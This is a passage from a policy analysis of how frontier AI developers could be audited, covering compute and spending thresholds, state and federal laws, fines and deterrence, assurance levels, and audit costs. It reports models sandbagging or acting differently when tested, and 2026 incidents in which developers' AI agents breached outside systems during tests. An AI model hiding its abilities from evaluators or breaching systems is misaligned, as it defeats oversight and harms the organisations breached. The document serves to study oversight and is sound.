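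A law may cover foreign and hidden developers without any regulator being able to reach them. An Illinois official could write to a Chinese laboratory that releases its model weights free online, but would struggle to collect a fine. A secretive company could also understate how much computing power it uses. Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosures, but the list will not show which developers should have filed and did not.

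Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends them as a first filter for identifying models that need closer attention. A company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against its chips and electricity use. Testing for dangerous abilities would be a better guide to danger, but it can't be done until the model exists, and a developer might miss an ability that users later discover. Using a threshold only as a first filter makes it acceptable for some harmless models to fall above it, but does much less to address dangerous models that fall below it.

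### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose defining the regulated class mainly by features of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. A company that spends $3 billion a year on research would be covered even if it trained each of its models with only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The company's duties would apply to its conduct as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models.

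Ball's proposal to regulate each AI developer as a company, instead of model by model, suits the risks that arise inside a laboratory before it releases anything. It would also spare a university or small company that trained one large model, and regulators would not need to redraw the class every time training methods changed. Financial regulators already supervise a bank as a whole instead of approving each loan. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*, and his proposal would place OpenAI in the regulated class.

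A rule based on company size might miss a small company that builds something dangerous. A spending threshold misses a capable model that was cheap to build, for much the same reason that a compute threshold does. It might also miss a distilled model, unless the developer spent heavily on other research. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires audits of high-risk systems instead of relying on size. Regulators then have to find those systems and judge their risk.

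Companies can also dispute what counts as research spending, or divide it among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act addresses the use of subsidiaries by adding up spending across affiliates. It also counts security and evaluation spending as AI development, so a company at $990 million could cross the threshold by adding $20 million of safety tests. The effect is probably small among companies that spend this much, but Congress could remove it by excluding those costs.

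American laws and bills mostly combine the two approaches, covering only companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a financial one. This keeps the class small but exempts any developer below either threshold. Covering companies that exceed either one would leave fewer gaps, but it would also mean auditing some large companies whose models pose little danger and some small ones that can barely afford the fee.

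Whatever measure the law uses, officials will need to update it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new statute, while Illinois officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years and to consider advances in efficiency, but lets the under secretary only raise them. If better methods made a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as dangerous as today's largest, Congress would have to pass another law to bring it into the regulated class.

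## Would reviewing every frontier developer deter misconduct?

How well audits deter misconduct depends on how likely a firm is to be audited, how likely the audit is to detect a violation, and how large the penalty is. For frontier AI, a law can make the audit certain at little cost. But Illinois, the only state that requires such audits, sets small fines, and auditors cannot yet detect many of the violations that matter most.

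Auditing every frontier developer is cheap because there are so few of them. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois act will probably apply to only a handful of developers today. If there were eight, auditing only the worst four would save only four audits a year, and the regulator would have little evidence for choosing those four.

### Fines smaller than a week's sales

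The $3 million maximum fine in Illinois is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.006 percent for one with $50 billion.

Suppose a new model would earn $1 million a day, and its developer can gain $7 million by skipping outside tests promised in its safety framework and releasing the model a week early. If the yearly audit has an 80 percent chance of catching the omission, the expected fine is $800,000 for a first violation and $2.4 million for a later one. Even an audit certain to catch the omission would not deter this developer, because the full fine of $1 million or $3 million would still be less than the gain.

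Congress could fix this without changing who gets audited. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations, so one lasting 100 days could cost $100 million. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues for audits backed by serious civil and criminal penalties. Until such a law passes, most of the deterrence has to come from losses other than legal penalties.

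### What else a developer could lose

Customers could impose a larger penalty than the state. Suppose a published finding that the developer skipped its tests has a 10 percent chance of costing it a $200 million contract. With the $1 million fine, the expected cost of a finding is $21 million. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, the expected penalty is $16.8 million, which is more than the $7 million gain.

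It is uncertain whether customers would react this way. Nearly every large online platform failed its first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act, with little visible effect on its business. Buyers of AI may care more, because a bank that builds its services on an unsafe model takes on some of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using customer pressure by writing audit requirements into government contracts. It also notes that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, and suggests that audits could give them the information they need to cover it.

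Investors might also discipline developers. Anthropic registered in November to sell shares to the public, and almost a third of its filing dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Investors would find an auditor's report that the company broke a particular promise harder to ignore than a filing, which can describe risks in general terms.

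Under a California law that Governor Newsom signed in September, a voluntary audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This reward resembles the bonus for honest taxpayers in Mookherjee and Png's model, except that the government does not pay for it. People harmed by an audited model may bear the cost instead, if they recover less in court.

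A blocked release would probably hurt a developer most. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend models unique. The federal government has already stopped one company's models without such a law. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, and two weeks in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to selected customers. At $1 million a day, a 19-day shutdown would cost $19 million, over six times the maximum fine in Illinois.

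But a penalty deters a violation only if complying makes the penalty less likely. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Under the compliance condition with mistaken penalties, g < a × (d − e) × F, a penalty of any size deters nothing if officials are as likely to block a careful developer as a careless one, because d − e is then zero. De Mooy recommends publishing the thresholds and keeping only the tests secret. Export rules for encryption did this for decades, so companies knew which products needed a review.

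### Checking a company against its own promises

Detection depends on what auditors look for. An Illinois-type audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the developer has promised in its framework that an outside laboratory will test, before release, whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor needs the laboratory's contract, its dated report, a record of the release decision and some proof that the laboratory tested the same model that customers received. The auditor could also interview staff to find out whether anyone read the report before approving the release.

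An auditor with these records has a good chance of noticing a skipped test, while one without them has to rely on what people remember. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late if companies do not keep records as events happen. An auditor learns much less from a document written in March to explain a decision made the previous June than from the message that approved it.

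The larger problem is still that the audit holds companies to their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that California's law even lets a developer drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its standards.

Strict audits might even make frameworks weaker. Once an auditor checks a company's promises, they become a liability, so its lawyers will want fewer and vaguer ones. The strength of this effect is still unknown because the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Public embarrassment may limit it, and the federal minimum standards in the FRONTIER Act would limit it further.

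### Before, during and after training

A technical review looks for danger directly, and what reviewers can find depends on when they arrive.

Before training starts, reviewers would need the plan for the run: how much computing power and data it will use, how smaller trial models behaved, how the company will protect the model from theft, and which results would make the company stop training. They can check that the safeguards exist and that somebody has authority to halt the run, but they can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

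During training, reviewers would need the company's saved versions of the model, its training logs and a full record of its chip use. They could then see whether the model reached a danger level the company had set for itself and, if so, whether the company stopped. A secret second training run would show up in the chip records as unexplained computing power. This kind of review requires experts to spend months inside the company, with access to its most valuable secrets. Mondaq reports that Governor Newsom's order of September 18 raises the possibility of placing verifiers on site at frontier developers.

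After training, reviewers can test the model. They would need a version without safeguards, to learn the worst it could do if someone disabled them, and permission to train it further, since a user might do that too. Governments have done some of this testing by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is the best direct evidence that outside reviewers can find problems developers miss. It does not show that review deters misconduct, because the companies had volunteered.

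Unlike a toy or a water sample, a finished AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested by behaving differently or performing worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Staff in a Las Vegas restaurant needed a warning from next door to prepare for the inspector, but a model that can recognise a test needs no outside warning. If an evaluation would normally reveal a dangerous behaviour 80 percent of the time, and the model hides it in half of the evaluations, the detection rate falls to 40 percent. Reviewers can make tests more realistic or examine the model's internal workings, but this takes more time and deeper access. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing, says oversight is getting harder as models become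 more powerful.

The results also go out of date. A developer can make a tested system riskier by giving a model a new tool, relaxing a filter or changing which requests go to which model. Brundage and colleagues say an accurate finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

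### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, founded AVERI and led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates in the table are forecasts made in January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon afterwards.

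| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Would miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to how systems work, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
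| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

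Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither would reliably catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. The deterrence condition assumes a firm that breaks rules on purpose, and such a firm would also hide the evidence if it could. Audits at the levels available today are therefore much better at catching carelessness than fraud. Catching carelessness is still useful, because many violations in other fields turned out to be mistakes.

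The Illinois audit does not fit neatly on this scale. Its auditors can see unredacted documents and must assess controls in detail, which resembles AAL-2, but they don't have to test a model, although even AAL-1 involves testing. The audit also cannot reach AAL-3 while developers pay their own auditors, because Brundage and colleagues require funding at that level to come from someone other than the developer.

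Most of the proposal concerns the company as a whole. A developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a much riskier model that only its staff can use, so an accurate audit of the chatbot could still give a misleading picture of the company. Suppose a company releases five models a year and its auditor closely examines one, chosen at random. An audit that would find 80 percent of violations in the model it covers then finds only 16 percent of violations across all five. The expected penalty in the earlier example drops from $16.8 million to about $3.4 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable again. Although the company is certain to be audited, any one of its models will probably go unexamined, and similar gaps may also explain why guaranteed audits failed to change large companies' tax returns.

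### Breaches at four leading developers

Targeted audits require a regulator to know which developers deserve suspicion. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported or confirmed that their models had breached outside systems during tests.

No mandatory audit uncovered these breaches, since no American law yet required one. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google and Meta have also acknowledged breaches.

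A regulator that chose its targets by reputation would have done badly. Anthropic is known for caution, and The Korea Times (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law. OpenAI has since backed the adequacy reviews in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support for regulation may be sincere, but a regulator evidently cannot use it to identify the companies whose models stay within bounds.

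The number of breaches is also a poor measure of carelessness. A company that runs more security tests on more capable models has more chances of a breach, and one that monitors its tests closely will notice more breaches. A developer with nothing to report might be careful, but it might also have less capable models than its rivals or not be looking for breaches. If every report led to six months of extra audits, developers would also have a reason to look less closely.

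Regulators can still use incidents to decide where to start. The Illinois act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After a known breach, investigators can ask narrow questions, such as who set up the test and why its network allowed an outside connection, without needing a general theory of safe AI development.

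This works best when someone outside the company is harmed and notices. A skipped test, a false risk summary or an undetected theft of a model may leave no victim to complain. Employees can report some of these violations. The Illinois act requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and AVERI's top level of assurance would add bounties for people who reveal hidden computing power. A tip from an engineer who saw the violation is a far better signal than a risk score, but it depends on the engineer recognising the problem and daring to report it.

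The timing of a review also matters, since one held shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the OpenAI breach. A yearly audit might have caught a habit of running tests on poorly isolated networks, but only if it covered test environments. A reviewer who checked the network's isolation before the test began would have had the best chance of preventing the attack.

### Fees, scarce auditors and secrets

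By AVERI's estimates, audit fees are small for companies of this size. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. Eight such audits would cost about $8 million a year. Requiring an AAL-1 audit of each of 40 new models instead would cost between $12 million and $24 million. Brundage and colleagues call their estimates very uncertain, and the company's own staff time would probably be an additional cost. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do the audits, which gives them some reason to make auditing look affordable.

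Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says that the Illinois act describes a profession that doesn't exist. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Auditors also need computing power, nearly 80 percent of which is in private hands.

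The audits would require a modest number of people. If each AAL-2 audit occupied ten specialists for four months, eight audits would take 320 person-months, or about 27 people working all year. But those people would need skills that the developers pay very well for, and could not have recently worked for the company they audit. If all eight audits fell due at once, they would require 80 specialists.

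A shortage of assessors could turn a safety rule into a barrier for developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, and argues that "The shortage does the work a ban would have done." The comparison applies best to a law that bars developers from releasing a model without an assessor's approval. The Illinois act lets developers keep operating during the audit, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve ongoing assessment for very large developers, who can outbid anyone for an assessor's time. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office check each year whether there are enough assessors.

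Giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and they would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Universal review adds a risk that they do not discuss at length. If three audit firms or one government agency reviewed every developer, a spy could collect the whole industry's secrets from a few places. Keeping sensitive material in reading rooms at each developer's site would reduce that risk.

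### Sixty days and a seven-week lead

A review before release can be expensive because it delays the release. Under Representative Gottheimer's bill, the NSA could take up to 60 days to review a model, including an extension. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically led the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for about seven weeks. A 60-day review would therefore last longer than a model usually stays in the lead.

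A review delay hurts a developer less if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose company A finishes a model on March 1 and company B finishes a better one on April 1. If both go through a 60-day review, A releases on April 30 and B on May 31, so A still leads for a month. Customers get both models two months late, including those who would use them to repair security flaws. If B is exempt because it is foreign or falls below a threshold, it releases on April 1 and A never leads.

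A selective review does the same competitive damage to whichever company the regulator picks. This is an argument for reviewing every company or none, and also against voluntary schemes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that any new rule avoid putting more cautious developers at a systematic disadvantage. A voluntary scheme would do so if only cautious developers joined.

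The actual delay could be shorter than 60 days. If the NSA tested the model while the developer finished its own safety tests, much of the review would add no delay.

### The case for reviewing everyone

AVERI wants audits of all frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage starts from the principle that companies should not "check their own homework" on safety, whether AI turns out to be ordinary or unusually dangerous. Brundage and colleagues add that buyers cannot see how much care a developer takes, so a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. If only the careful companies paid for audits, they would fall behind. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss why AVERI wants audits to cover the organisation instead of one model at a time.

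Evidence from other fields supports much of this. Gujarat's factories polluted less once auditors had an incentive to report truthfully, and inspections of accounting firms seem to have improved their audits. But Gujarat's auditors measured smoke and water against numerical limits, and a second team could repeat the measurements two weeks later. AI auditors have few agreed limits to apply, and a developer might change its system before a second team arrived. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan for federal regulation for not stating the prerequisites on which its third-party audits depend.

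MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer wants the government to check for the most serious risks itself, although he accepts that outside testers can help developers. An agency that studies foreign cyberattacks knows which abilities would be new to an attacker, and it does not depend on the developer for future business. It could also review every model before its public release, while harm can still be prevented.

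Mandatory testing of children's products is the nearest precedent, but a model's dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than lead in paint. The collapse of thrift supervision in the 1980s is a warning about staffing. In June Ball reported that the government had hired an expert from the industry to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and fired him within days. He also reported that much of the centre's staff had been ordered to stop work. The NSA may be better staffed, but the bill would give it a lot of new work.

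Hatheway adds that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Gottheimer's bill partly meets this objection, since it would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes a related demand for private audits, that the government keep its own power to act when private assurers fail. Silicon Valley Bank and the Upper Big Branch mine are strong evidence for Hatheway's point, because inspectors at both found problems that nobody made the company fix.

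### Transparency first

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* in 2026. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits could still follow, so his view is more about what should come first than a rejection of universal audits.

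There is a good argument for that order. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. If developers first had to publish their methods and report their incidents, legislators would know more about what an audit should check. Auditors under the Digital Services Act had no such benchmark because its duties are vague, so they mostly checked paperwork. Disclosure also costs less than auditing and doesn't require a new profession.

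Self-reporting is much weaker than outside checks at detecting misconduct. Danish taxpayers evaded far more tax on income they reported themselves than on income their employers reported, and managers of small US companies disclosed too few weaknesses in their financial controls when they were exempt from an outside audit of those controls. AI differs from tax returns in that outsiders can test a released chatbot, but they cannot test an internal model or see how a company decided to release a model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours limited regulation, warns that even reporting can become a formality, with companies filing quarterly summaries when nothing has changed.

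Other critics of heavy regulation disagree about what to do instead. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes licensing because it would concentrate too much power over a general technology in one agency, but he wants private organisations to verify developers' safety claims. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. A hospital regulator cannot stop a laboratory's unreleased model from attacking another company, though hospitals and banks do need their own checks, and Brundage and colleagues agree that developer audits are only one layer.

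### Waiting for an incident

Supporters of incident-led enforcement can point out that regulators have learned more from the 2026 breaches than from any routine audit so far. Regulators who investigate after a breach examine a real event, spend nothing on companies whose models caused no incident, and give a court something concrete to punish. Becker's case for rare checks and large penalties also supports this approach. Faster reporting would strengthen it, and De Mooy mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to pass reports of serious incidents to Congress.

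US workplace safety agencies and nuclear regulators both respond to incidents, which often makes sense because small failures can reveal a hazard before it causes a large one. For example, an attack on a software platform may reveal a flaw in how companies isolate their tests. The approach fails if the first serious incident is the catastrophe. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, workers found the damaged reactor lid before it failed, but the indicators had given little warning. If a catastrophe does more damage than the company can pay for, a court cannot collect the difference.

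A regulator can combine regular reviews with investigations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes that the government examine every covered developer itself and eventually assign one accredited verifier to each area of risk, so that companies could no longer choose a lenient one. The government could also order extra examinations for cause. Under this plan, investigators could have entered OpenAI within days of the attack on Hugging Face, while the other developers still faced their ordinary examinations.
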